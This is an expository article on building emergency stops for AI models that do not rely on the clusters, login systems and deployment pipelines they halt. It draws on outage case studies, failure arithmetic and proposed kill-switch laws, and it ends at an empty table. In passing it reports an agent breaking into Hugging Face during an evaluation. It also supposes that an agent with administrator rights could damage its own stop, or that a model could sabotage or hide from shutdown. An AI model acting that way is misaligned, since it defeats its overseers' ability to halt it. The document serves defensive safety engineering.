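# Emergency stops for AI systems that do not depend on the systems they halt

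## What an emergency stop is and what a deployment pipeline does

An emergency stop is a control that halts a system, or cuts off its ability to act, as soon as someone orders it. The best-known example is the red button on a factory machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for such buttons, defines the emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce a hazard. It must be available at all times. It overrides everything else the machine is doing, but it must not impair other protections such as fire suppression.

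Companies that develop and run AI want the same control over their models. A large model runs on many computers at once in a data center. Its operators may need to halt a model that is answering the public, a model in training, or an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools. Staff can rarely reach a plug to halt one of these, so they normally go through the company's own login page, internal network, administration console and the system that releases new versions of programs. Any of these can be broken when somebody needs to stop the model, and the fault that makes the stop necessary may be what broke them, so an emergency stop has to work without them.

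### One change on its way through the pipeline

A deployment pipeline is the chain of systems that builds, tests, approves and rolls out changes to running software. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud computing division, sent the US standards agency NIST a 2020 article in which the engineer Clare Liguori follows a change through AWS's pipeline from start to finish. Google's *Release Engineering* describes the equivalent systems at Google.

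Suppose an engineer wants to lower the number of requests a model server accepts at once, which means editing one line in a settings file. The engineer first logs in through the company's login system, which at OpenAI is Microsoft's Entra ID, according to OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*. The engineer then sends the edit to the code host, the service that stores the company's source code and its history. Merging the edit into the main copy of the code starts the pipeline.

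Build machines then turn the source into a package that a server can install. The pipeline signs the package so that later steps can check where it came from. AWS disconnects its build machines from the network during builds. Google allows only known versions of tools and libraries, so that two people who build the same revision on different machines get the same result.

AWS then tests the package in a series of trial environments. The last one resembles production (the machines that serve real customers) as closely as possible, including its alarms. The new version first runs there on a single machine alongside the old version for perhaps 30 minutes or an hour, to check whether the two can work together.

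Companies require approval at different points. At AWS, a team member must approve a code change before it is merged, and no one needs to review it after that. Google uses access lists to control separately who may approve a code change, create a release or deploy one. The lists work only while Google's systems can identify who is making a request, so approval also depends on the login system.

The last step is a staged rollout, in which the pipeline hands over to cluster administration, the software that decides which job runs on which computer and that starts, replaces and deletes jobs. OpenAI uses Kubernetes for this, and Google uses its own system, Borg. At AWS the new version goes first to one machine, or a similarly small unit, that handles at most ten percent of a region's requests. The pipeline waits at least an hour, then replaces the remaining machines in batches, with no more than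 a third of them out of service at a time. It waits at least 12 hours after the first region and at least two to four hours after each later group of regions. A typical change reaches every region in four or five business days. Throughout, the parts of the pipeline find one another through network naming, the service that translates names, such as the code host's, into numerical addresses, so if naming fails, even healthy machines cannot find each other.

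The pipeline also returns affected machines to the previous version if an alarm goes off during a rollout. It will not begin a new rollout while an alarm is active unless a developer overrides the block, and most teams do not let it start rollouts at night or on weekends. For an urgent fix, AWS shortens the waiting times but requires some of its most senior engineers to review the change, which still passes through every step. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists manual emergency workflows that skip steps as a bad practice.

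Settings and feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on or off while it runs, are deployed the same way. AWS gives them their own pipeline with the same staged rollout, because a bad flag can do as much damage as bad code. A software "off switch" may therefore be much slower than its name suggests. This caution makes sense for operators who fear a bad change more than a late one, but someone who needs to halt a system is more worried about delay.

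### Four acts that people confuse

When people say "shut it down" during an incident, they may mean an emergency stop, a rollback, an orderly shutdown or isolation for repair. These actions have different purposes and very different acceptable delays.

An emergency stop exists to end harm that is happening or about to happen, so it has to act in seconds or less, though the exact limit for AI is unsettled. The trade publisher TechTarget says a stop for AI agents should take effect within fractions of a second because agents act at computer speed, but it offers no measurements. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI's Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's model output, takes up to 35 seconds. The right figure presumably depends on how much damage the system can do per second. Revoking the credentials an agent uses to reach networks and tools also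 counts as an emergency stop, because the agent can no longer act even though the model keeps computing.

A rollback returns software or settings to an earlier version, usually through the deployment pipeline. It is meant to restore good service, and a few minutes is normally fast enough. At AWS, the rollback has often begun before the engineer on duty responds to the alarm. But a rollback is a poor way to halt a system, because AWS designs rollbacks to keep the service running. In a typical rolling deployment, at least 66 percent of the machines keep serving requests. A rollback also works only if the earlier version was harmless. If a model has behaved badly for months before anyone noticed, restoring the previous version will not solve the problem.

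Halting a rollout is different again. It keeps a bad version from spreading to more machines, but those that already have it keep running. The deployment system in Slack's *Shipyard* can halt a rollout automatically when a service looks unhealthy. TechTarget uses "rollback" in another sense, to mean undoing an agent's changes to files or databases. Such repairs make most sense once the agent has stopped.

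An orderly shutdown ends work without losing any of it. The program finishes the requests it has accepted, saves its state and exits. A training run would also save a copy of the model so that training could resume later. This can take minutes or hours, and the program has to carry out these steps itself, which it may not do in an emergency. An emergency stop can also follow a sequence of steps without being orderly in this sense. ISO allows a predetermined sequence where an abrupt halt would create a new hazard, but the sequence must run without further intervention, and no other function of the machine may take precedence over it.

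Isolation for repair keeps a system off while people work on it. In a factory, a mechanic who is about to reach into a machine padlocks its power supply in the off position. Speed hardly matters here; what matters is that the lock holds until the mechanic is out. ISO notes that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up, so pressing the red button is no substitute for the padlock. Software has the same hazard in a sharper form, since cluster administration commonly restarts any job that dies. Investigators who want to examine a halted agent have to bar it from starting again as well as kill it. (TechTarget calls it "isolation" when operators cut a running agent off from its tools. Under the definitions used here, that is an emergency stop.)

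### The route a command takes

Whether an emergency stop works during a failure depends largely on the path between the person who orders it and the system that has to halt. Infrastructure engineers have several terms for that path.

The control plane is the part of an infrastructure that administers machines and jobs, and the data plane is the part that does the work users see. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* takes the terms from network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane sets the rules for moving them. In a cloud service, the control plane launches a new virtual machine, which belongs to the data plane once it is running. AWS considers control planes more likely to fail because they combine complicated workflows, business logic and databases, whereas it keeps data planes simple.

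It also builds its services so that the data plane carries on in its existing state when the control plane goes down, a property that AWS's *Static stability* explains. This helps customers who need their stored files, but it also means that a model keeps running when an outage prevents anyone from halting it through the control plane. AWS's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* adds that the most reliable recovery mechanisms require the fewest changes. This probably applies to stops too, since a stop that must launch a new job to kill an old one has more ways to fail than one that withdraws something the old job needs.

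A command is in-band if it travels through the same channels as the system's ordinary traffic, and out-of-band if it travels through separate ones. An order to halt sent over the cluster's own network is in-band. A phone call to a technician who then opens a breaker by hand is out-of-band, provided that the phone does not use that network. CSF Tools' *SC-37*, which reproduces an entry from NIST's catalogue of security controls, lists physically separate network paths, direct access at the machine and the postal service as examples of out-of-band channels. According to the entry's guidance, trouble on the in-band channel will not affect the out-of-band one, but this is true only if the separation is complete. A second network with its own cables is not fully separate if it relies on the same password and login system as the first.

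Break-glass access is emergency access that bypasses the normal login or approval route. The company logs it and reviews it afterwards. For example, an engineer might take a sealed password from a safe and use it on a server while the login system is down. AWS recommends friction, close monitoring and time limits for such access, with controls at least as strict as those on the normal route. Anyone who relies on break-glass access for an emergency stop has to find out how many seconds that friction adds.

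A fail-closed system stops when the service that controls it is unreachable, while a fail-open system keeps running. OpenAI's Control Room fails closed, refusing every request for model output if the service becomes unavailable. An AWS virtual machine fails open when its control plane fails.

### What makes a stop independent

Builders often call an emergency stop independent, which can mean that it has separate parts, a different mechanism or a separate authority in charge of it. A stop can have any one of these without the others.

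Separate parts means that the stop and the system share no equipment, including computers, networks, power supplies and login services. This is meant to prevent common-cause failure, in which one event disables two things that people had counted on to fail separately. Google's release tool, Rapid, lacks this independence. It runs as a Borg job on Google's production servers, which lets it handle thousands of release requests at once. That design is reasonable for a release tool but would be a mistake for an emergency stop, because a fault in Borg could disable both the service and the means of halting it.

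Using stops that work in different ways, which safety engineers call diversity, guards against design faults. Two copies of the same stop program on separate computers contain the same bugs, and one malformed message could crash both. A program that refuses a model's requests and a hand-operated switch that cuts the power share no code. A NIST control for such switches, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, calls for emergency power switches that authorized staff can reach and that are protected against use by anyone else. It applies mainly to places such as data centers and server rooms.

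Separate authority means that whoever orders the stop needs no approval from the people who run the system. The fast route through AWS's pipeline would not qualify because it includes a review by senior engineers, though that review may be sensible for an urgent software fix. A team whose product launch or training run is at stake has reasons to wait for more evidence before stopping the system. If a manager has to sign off, the stop can't be used until someone finds that manager and gets approval, even if it has its own network and mechanism.

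The central requirement is that an emergency stop be independent of the system it halts. A stop is not independent if it needs the system, or anything the system can break, to be working.

The words "anything it can break" cover even services that nobody would list as part of the system, such as a login service that it floods with requests or a naming service that goes down with it. If the system is an agent with administrator rights, they also cover everything those rights extend to, because the agent can break it, by mistake or otherwise. The test is mainly about parts, though, so mechanism and authority need their own checks. It will not find a bug that two separate stops share, and it finds a problem of authority only where the approval itself has to pass through equipment that the system can break.

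A rollback fails the test at nearly every step because it needs the login system, cluster administration and network naming, and often the code host and build machines. OpenAI had this problem in December 2024, when a faulty change overloaded the cluster administration that its engineers needed to remove the change.

TechTarget's "manual button" is a closer case. TechTarget wants the stop outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that it doesn't need the model's cooperation. But the button is on the agent's dashboard. If the dashboard runs on the same cluster as the agent, or requires a login through a service that the agent can overload, the button may fail when that cluster or service does. A break-glass password would get an engineer past the broken login, but no further if the next step is to ask cluster administration to delete the job.

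A hand-operated power switch in the server room does not depend on the AI system it halts, as long as the door lock does not check badges against the same login system the AI system uses.

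## Why the deployment pipeline cannot be the emergency stop

Companies that run AI models can already use their deployment pipeline to remove a program from thousands of machines, so they may reasonably ask why they should build a separate emergency stop. Staff use the pipeline every day and know how it behaves, and in many outages it is enough. On July 14, 2026, a routing change sent ChatGPT's web traffic to too few machines, and OpenAI fixed the problem after about 40 minutes by reversing the change (OpenAI, 2026). A year earlier, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), engineers rolled back faulty code even though it had reached a control plane cluster.

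An emergency stop has to work in worse conditions than a routine deployment does. The pipeline may be too slow, or the fault that caused the emergency may have disabled it too. Even if the pipeline works, a hurried change can do more harm than the original problem.

### Slow even when it works

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined how Microsoft's engineers ended serious incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. Faulty code caused 21.5 percent of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6 percent by fixing code, because writing a fix and taking it through the pipeline takes too long. They ended 15.2 percent with a rollback and 22.4 percent with improvised measures, such as blocking an abusive user or slowing down a customer whose requests were overloading the service. Microsoft keeps secret how long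 each method took.

An automatic rollback is quicker, but it begins only when an alarm goes off. In the Microsoft data, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3 percent of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other cloud services. Monitors have particular trouble detecting bad answers from a model, because the servers stay healthy and every request succeeds.

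In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update went out on April 25 and the rollback began on April 28. Much of the delay presumably went on noticing the problem and deciding what to do, which a faster mechanism would not have shortened. But before starting the rollback, OpenAI used a quicker measure: it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it did this late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the harm quickly.

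Some companies are now slowing their pipelines on purpose. On August 19, 2026, a deployment left incompatible settings in the systems that check ChatGPT logins, and some users could not sign in for about half an hour. OpenAI responded by making rollbacks staged by default, with faster paths only for emergencies (OpenAI, 2026). Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many other companies' websites, had two outages in late 2025 after it sent configuration changes to hundreds of cities at once. Under its *Code Orange* plan, such changes go through the same controlled rollout as new software. Both decisions should prevent outages, but they also make the ordinary pipeline less suitable as an emergency stop.

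### OpenAI's outage of December 11, 2024

Engineers are worse off when they cannot remove a program than when they can only remove it slowly. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) reports that on December 11, 2024, engineers knew within minutes which program they had to remove but could not remove it from any cluster for more than an hour.

The outage began with an attempt to make the company's systems more reliable. Engineers had prepared a telemetry service, a program that collects measurements, to watch the control planes of OpenAI's hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. On December 10 they tried it on a test cluster and saw no problem. At 2:23 pm the next day they merged the change, and between 2:51 and 3:20 the pipeline applied it to every cluster. (OpenAI also gives 3:12 as the time of deployment, without explaining the difference.)

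The program made every node, meaning every computer in a cluster, send demanding queries to the API servers, which receive all administrative requests for the cluster. Larger clusters had more nodes sending queries, and each query took more work to answer. If that work grew in proportion to cluster size, a cluster ten times as big as the test cluster would have had about a hundred times the load. This would explain why the test went well and the largest clusters had the worst problems.

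Cached addresses then hid the damage. OpenAI's services needed the control plane to look up one another's addresses, but each node cached recent addresses for about 20 minutes, so the services kept working while the rollout continued. The pipeline monitored the health of the services but did not monitor the clusters closely enough, so it did not halt. When the cached addresses expired, the services lost contact with one another, and their repeated lookups added to the load on the control plane.

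Alarms alerted the engineers at 3:13, and they identified the cause at 3:16, the same minute customers began to notice a problem. Despite this very fast diagnosis, the pipeline kept installing the faulty program for another four minutes, and the effect on customers peaked at 3:40. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38, more than four hours after it.

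Most of that delay came from the way Kubernetes deletes things. To remove a program, an administrator sends an order to the API servers, which record it and pass it on to the nodes. In this case the API servers were so busy with the telemetry program's queries that they could not process the order to delete it. An engineer who runs large Kubernetes clusters at another company pointed out on ahmet.im that Kubernetes can rank administrators' requests above those of programs, though the engineer did not know whether OpenAI used this feature. The feature might have let the order through, but it protects only against overload. An order that depends on the API servers will still fail if they crash or lose their network connection.

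The engineers pursued three workarounds at once:

- They made the clusters smaller, so that fewer nodes sent queries.
- They blocked network access to the administrative interface, which kept new queries out and gave the API servers time to recover.
- They added API server capacity to deal with the requests that were already waiting.

Together these gave the engineers enough control to delete the telemetry service. Some clusters needed more manual work because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time.

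Blocking the network came closest to an emergency stop, because it took away something the faulty program needed without requiring the cluster to carry out a command. But the engineers had to devise it during the outage. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up*, a reliability engineer compares their situation to that of Facebook's staff in 2021, who also lost their repair tools in an outage, and notes that any of the three workarounds could have made things worse.

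Nobody needed to halt a dangerous model that afternoon, and the outage might not have halted one. OpenAI's products went down because their components could not locate one another. A training run or an agent with connections already open might have continued for hours.

After an outage in December 2024, OpenAI promised to build break-glass access so that engineers could always reach the API servers. On the night of June 9, 2025, many of the servers that run its models lost their network connections because of an automatic operating system update. Recovery took more than 15 hours, and OpenAI acknowledged that it took longer because the company had no break-glass tool for reconnecting the servers quickly. This was a different tool from the one promised in December, so OpenAI may have kept that promise and still had a gap in its emergency access.

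Companies that build their tools on their own products are especially exposed to this kind of shared failure. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a configuration change that made almost all of the company's public services crash and restart repeatedly. Many of its troubleshooting and communication tools ran behind the crashing programs. An engineer rolled the change back within five minutes, which counts in the pipeline's favor, but Google also credits luck, because the engineer happened to be following chat channels where colleagues were complaining about lost access. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own security products, so a failure of its whole network also locked its staff out of the tools for repairing it. In 2026 a follow-up to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reported that the company had built backup login routes for 18 key services.

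### When the pipeline undoes the rollback

OpenAI had a different problem with its pipeline on July 25, 2026. At about 1:59 am Pacific time, a configuration update changed how requests reached an internal service that ChatGPT and other products needed for logins. The update was incompatible with the running version of the service, and some users got errors. Engineers rolled the update back and restored service by about 2:50. But a bug in the deployment system had kept the bad configuration from being blocked properly (OpenAI, 2026). An automated deployment applied it again, and the errors returned at about 4:24. The engineers rolled it back again, blocked it correctly and ended the second disruption by 4:58.

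The rollback worked both times, but it did not last. Automated deployment brings machines into line with the configuration on record, so it will undo any change that the record does not reflect. If someone halts a model by deploying an "off" setting, a later deployment can switch it back on. In July the fault came back after an hour and a half, in the middle of the night. Users' errors made it obvious, but a halted agent that quietly resumed work might go unnoticed.

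### Knight Capital's rollback

On August 1, 2012, a rollback made an emergency much worse at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July its technicians installed new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time. One technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's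 order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million on shares it had not meant to trade.

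Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. They reasonably suspected the new code, since it was the latest change, and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. But the previous version included Power Peg, and the incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to send unwanted orders too.

The SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the flow of orders regardless of which code each server was running. The rollback could not help because it depended on the staff understanding the problem, which they did not.

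Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute. With a stop that took 35 seconds, like OpenAI's Control Room, Knight would have lost roughly $6 million while it took effect. The stop would not have reversed trades already made, and someone would still have had to decide to use it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

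### The arithmetic of shared failure

A pipeline that works nearly all the time can still be too unreliable to serve as an emergency stop. The calculation below shows why, using hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a pipeline is down 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If those outages had nothing to do with emergencies, a stop that relied on the pipeline would fail in one emergency out of 200. Now suppose that one emergency in ten also disables the pipeline. Out of 1,000 emergencies, the stop would fail in those 100 and, because the pipeline is down by coincidence 0.5 percent of the time, in an average of 4.5 of the other 900. The total is 104.5 failures, or about 10.5 percent, which is roughly 20 times the rate if outages and emergencies were unrelated.

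Cutting the pipeline's ordinary downtime by 90 percent hardly helps, because the stop still fails in just over 10 percent of emergencies. If engineers instead ensure that only one emergency in 100 disables the pipeline, the failure rate drops to about 1.5 percent, even with the original downtime.

The "one in ten" is not a measurement. Some parts of a pipeline belong to outside suppliers and fail independently. *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub, which many companies use to host code and to build and release software, had five outages in August 2026. Such outages count toward the 0.5 percent. OpenAI's write-ups of six of its own outages give some evidence about the overlap. In three of them (July 2025, July 14, 2026 and August 2026), engineers reversed or removed the faulty change and reported no difficulty. On July 25, 2026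 they had to do it twice, in December 2024 they were locked out, and in June 2025 they had to rebuild servers that had lost their network. Six outages that a company chose to write up cannot give a rate, but they make it hard to argue that the overlap is close to zero. It could be larger when the emergency is an AI agent with administrator rights, because the agent may be able to damage the pipeline itself.

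The same reasoning applies to a company that installs two stops. In safety engineering, a control's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not work when someone needs it. Suppose each stop has a 1 percent probability of failure on demand. If the failures are independent, both stops fail in 1 percent of 1 percent of emergencies, or one in 10,000.

Suppose instead that a tenth of each stop's failures come from events that disable both, such as the loss of a login service they share. These events account for 0.1 percent of emergencies. Each stop also fails for separate reasons 0.9 percent of the time, and the two separate failures coincide in 0.9 percent of 0.9 percent of cases, or about 0.008 percent. The total is about 0.11 percent, which is 11 times the figure for independent stops. If *p* is the probability that one stop fails and *β* is the share of its failures that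 hit both, the chance of losing both is approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The first term, the shared one, makes up more than 90 percent of the total here. Adding a third stop that used the same login service would leave the total at about 0.1 percent, while halving the shared portion would lower it to about 0.06 percent. A company with money for one improvement should therefore usually look for what its stops have in common before it buys another.

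### The case for using the pipeline anyway

Engineers have good reason to distrust anything that bypasses the pipeline, because unreviewed and hurried changes cause outages. One of Cloudflare's two outages in 2025 began when it rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. In March 2026, a faulty code deployment took Amazon's shopping site down for nearly six hours. After a run of outages, some linked to AI coding tools, Amazon told junior and mid-level engineers to have more senior colleagues approve AI-assisted changes, according to a news report that SoylentNews (2026) reposted. In November 2026, former security officials gave a similar warning about rushed security fixes, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*.

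*Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues at Google, recommends that the system for emergency changes be the regular one "turned up to maximum". A company then has only one system to maintain, and its staff use it constantly. The paper argues that untested emergency procedures will not work when people need them. When one of Google's exercises went wrong, for example, engineers tried to roll back the change and could not, because they had never tested the rollback.

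This advice makes most sense for changes that nobody can prepare beforehand. A patch for a flaw discovered this morning is new code, so it needs a build, tests and a cautious rollout. An emergency stop puts the system into the same state every time, so its designers can choose that state months earlier, ask colleagues to review it and rehearse the steps that lead to it. During the emergency, the operator decides only whether to use the stop and on what. No new code enters the system, so most of the pipeline's checks would not apply.

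AWS's *Rely on the data plane and not the control plane during recovery* similarly advises customers to create whatever a recovery will need before trouble starts. For its own "big red buttons", AWS suggests first using the data plane to keep work away from the failing site, and only then attempting changes through the control plane. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues at Google, tells engineers to identify such a button before they make any risky change. It describes an engineer who narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a bad change could spread from it.

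The disagreement with Joyner and colleagues is also narrower than their rule suggests. They want special access for when normal access has failed completely, with credentials that do not come from the usual login services. They object to maintaining a second system for releasing software, but an emergency stop does not have to be such a system.

However, reviewers can approve a halted state in advance without knowing everything that depends on the system being up. The Google exercise in which the rollback failed was a small, planned cutoff. After a thorough review, engineers blocked access to one test database out of a hundred. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could not use key systems, and restoring access took up to an hour. Walcer and colleagues describe a similar surprise at YouTube in 2016, when engineers tried to relieve an outage by shedding load (deliberately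 turning some requests away). This caused a cascading failure, in which each overloaded part passes its load to the next.

An operator can also apply the right action to the wrong machines. Google once used a familiar automated procedure to retire a small group of servers and wipe their disks. Someone submitted the request twice. The first run worked, but on the second a bug turned an empty list of machines into a list of all the machines at similar sites worldwide. A stop that lets the operator choose a target could go wrong in the same way, although halting too many machines is much easier to repair than erasing them. The engineers limited the damage by disabling all of the team's automation, which served as a crude emergency stop.

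Approval can also go out of date. Power Peg worked when Knight used it, then sat unused on the servers for nine years while the code around it changed. An emergency stop is also code that hardly ever runs, in a system that engineers alter every day, so a review from two years ago is weak evidence of what it will do now. Outdated approval matters least for a research run that nothing else relies on, and more for a model that thousands of other companies' programs use, because halting the model changes all those programs at once and nobody has reviewed what they will do.

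## What safety standards and laws require of a stop

Almost all laws, regulations and standards on stopping AI systems, trading programs, factory machines and chemical plants require the ability to stop them. Fewer require the stop to be independent of the system it halts, or require anyone to test it, and the AI rules are the least specific.

### AI laws

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run a power grid, so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A safe state is the condition in which a halted system does the least harm.

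Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit for the halt and does not prohibit a stop button that relies on the system's servers, network and login service. A button on the agent's own dashboard would presumably qualify. Companies must test a high-risk system against the act's requirements before they sell it, which should include pressing the button at least once, but they do not have to test the button while the login service is down. The act also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 does not cover a model in training.

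The act originally required most high-risk systems to comply by August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the deadline to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machines. Most companies probably do not have to comply yet.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down.

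The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a copy dated ten days before its introduction, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

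- stop inference, which means running the model to produce output
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write these duties into rules, which it would then update every year.

Companies would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident". An incident is covered if an AI system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended behavior also counts if it causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. After such an incident, the department could order the company to use any of its shutdown abilities. The company could ask the department to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million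 a day for defying an emergency order. Because the company would carry out the order, the government would have no switch of its own, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

The bill does not require the stop to be independent of the system, to work within a set time or to pass a test. A company could probably comply by employing people who know how to delete the model's jobs through cluster administration, the method that failed OpenAI's engineers in December 2024. The drafters clearly expected that a model might interfere with its own shutdown, since they made this a covered incident. But the bill's remedy is to order the company to shut the system down, and the company might have to use the mechanism that the system has just sabotaged.

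Federal officials would check, by audit or on-site inspection, whether a company had obeyed an emergency order, but the bill does not provide for routine checks beforehand. It also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, so a company that found out during an emergency that its stop was broken might avoid a fine. Homeland Security could close some of these gaps when it writes the rules. It would also have to publish, within 180 days, standards for shutting down AI systems, but those standards would be voluntary.

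Broadband Breakfast raises a different problem, that the bill might not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, objects to any such mandate. He warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies would do the minimum the law requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". This criticism fits the current text well, because a company could meet its requirements with a stop that fails in an outage. But it is as much a reason to write a more exact requirement as to have none.

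On November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. At least ten more members had cosponsored it by October 5, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on January 3. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and leave the company in charge of the switch. In September 2026 Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul objected that such an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, but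 Kennedy rejected that as a delay.

### Trading rules

Financial regulators have required emergency controls for longer. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, which Knight Capital violated in 2012, requires brokers that send orders directly to exchanges to block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, so that a customer who wants to keep trading cannot loosen them. The broker must also review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

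This places the controls under an authority separate from the broker's customers, but it does not separate them from the broker's own trading system, where Knight's problem arose.

EU rules on algorithmic trading, in which a program decides when and how to place orders, come closer to requiring an emergency stop. Trading firms must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange. Exchanges need a similar function, so they can cancel a firm's orders even when the firm's own systems have failed. Firms must also validate their trading systems and controls every year.

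But Knight needed to keep its program from sending new orders, and canceling pending orders does not do that. AI companies likewise have to decide whether a stop should discard an agent's pending actions, prevent it from starting new ones, or do both.

### Machinery rules

ISO's 2015 standard for emergency stops requires more than any of these laws. The stop must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions, and it must stay in force until somebody resets it by hand. Until then, no start command may have any effect on what the stop has halted. Releasing the button must not start the machine either, so restarting takes a second, deliberate action.

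In practice, the standard comes close to requiring an independent stop, though it does not use the word "independent" in these requirements. The stop must be available at all times, so it cannot fail whenever the machine's controls fail. It must also override the controls, so they must not be able to ignore it. The designer still has to work out which shared parts would keep the stop from meeting these requirements, which is much harder for a model running on thousands of computers than for a lathe.

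ISO also requires designers to make the stop safe enough that an operator can decide whether to press it without having to consider the consequences. For AI, this means somebody has to work out at the design stage how a halt will affect the programs that depend on the model. If the operator must first find out whether a hospital uses the model, the control is not an emergency stop in ISO's sense.

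The ISO standard forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other protections. By the same principle, an AI company could not justify giving an agent broad access to its network by saying that staff can always switch the agent off. The standard also does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk.

EU law requires machinery manufacturers to fit emergency stops. The requirement is in the 2006 Machinery Directive, and a manufacturer that follows the European edition of the ISO standard can be legally presumed to meet it. Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the directive from January 20, 2027 and keeps the basic duty. If a safety function relies on software that changes its own behavior by learning, the regulation also requires an outside body to assess it before the product goes on sale.

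### Process plants

The clearest requirement for independence applies to chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. In a vessel that becomes dangerous at high pressure, an ordinary control system continuously adjusts the inflow to keep the pressure in a useful range. A safety interlock shuts the inlet valve if the pressure reaches a fixed limit, regardless of what the ordinary controls are doing. The interlock consists of a sensor, a "logic solver" that triggers the shutdown when the sensor's reading reaches the limit, and a "final element", in this case the valve.

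The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) explains that safety functions have to be more reliable than ordinary ones because their failure can injure or kill people, while the failure of a production function is usually just inconvenient. Sharing parts with the control system would also expose an interlock to common-cause failure. For example, one stuck sensor could both let the pressure rise and keep the interlock from detecting it.

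IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires the ordinary controls to be separate from the safety system and independent enough not to compromise it. A company can avoid this only by building the ordinary controls to the safety standard too, which is expensive.

The standard also covers failures of the safety system itself. Unless the plant's safety specification provides otherwise, staff must have a manual control, such as a button, that operates the final element without going through the logic solver, so they can still close the valve if the safety computer freezes.

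AI companies could adapt this rule more directly than the others. The ordinary controls correspond to cluster administration, and the logic solver to a central service that decides whether to cut off a model. The manual button would be a way to cut the model off when both have failed. The rule has a limit, because the button and the logic solver may act on the same valve, and a stuck valve would defeat both. Nuclear regulators deal with this by requiring a second means of shutdown that works differently.

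IEC 61511 requires regular proof tests, in which staff operate a safety function to find faults that would otherwise stay hidden until an emergency. The table compares the rules on independence and testing.

| Rule | Independence | Testing |
|---|---|---|
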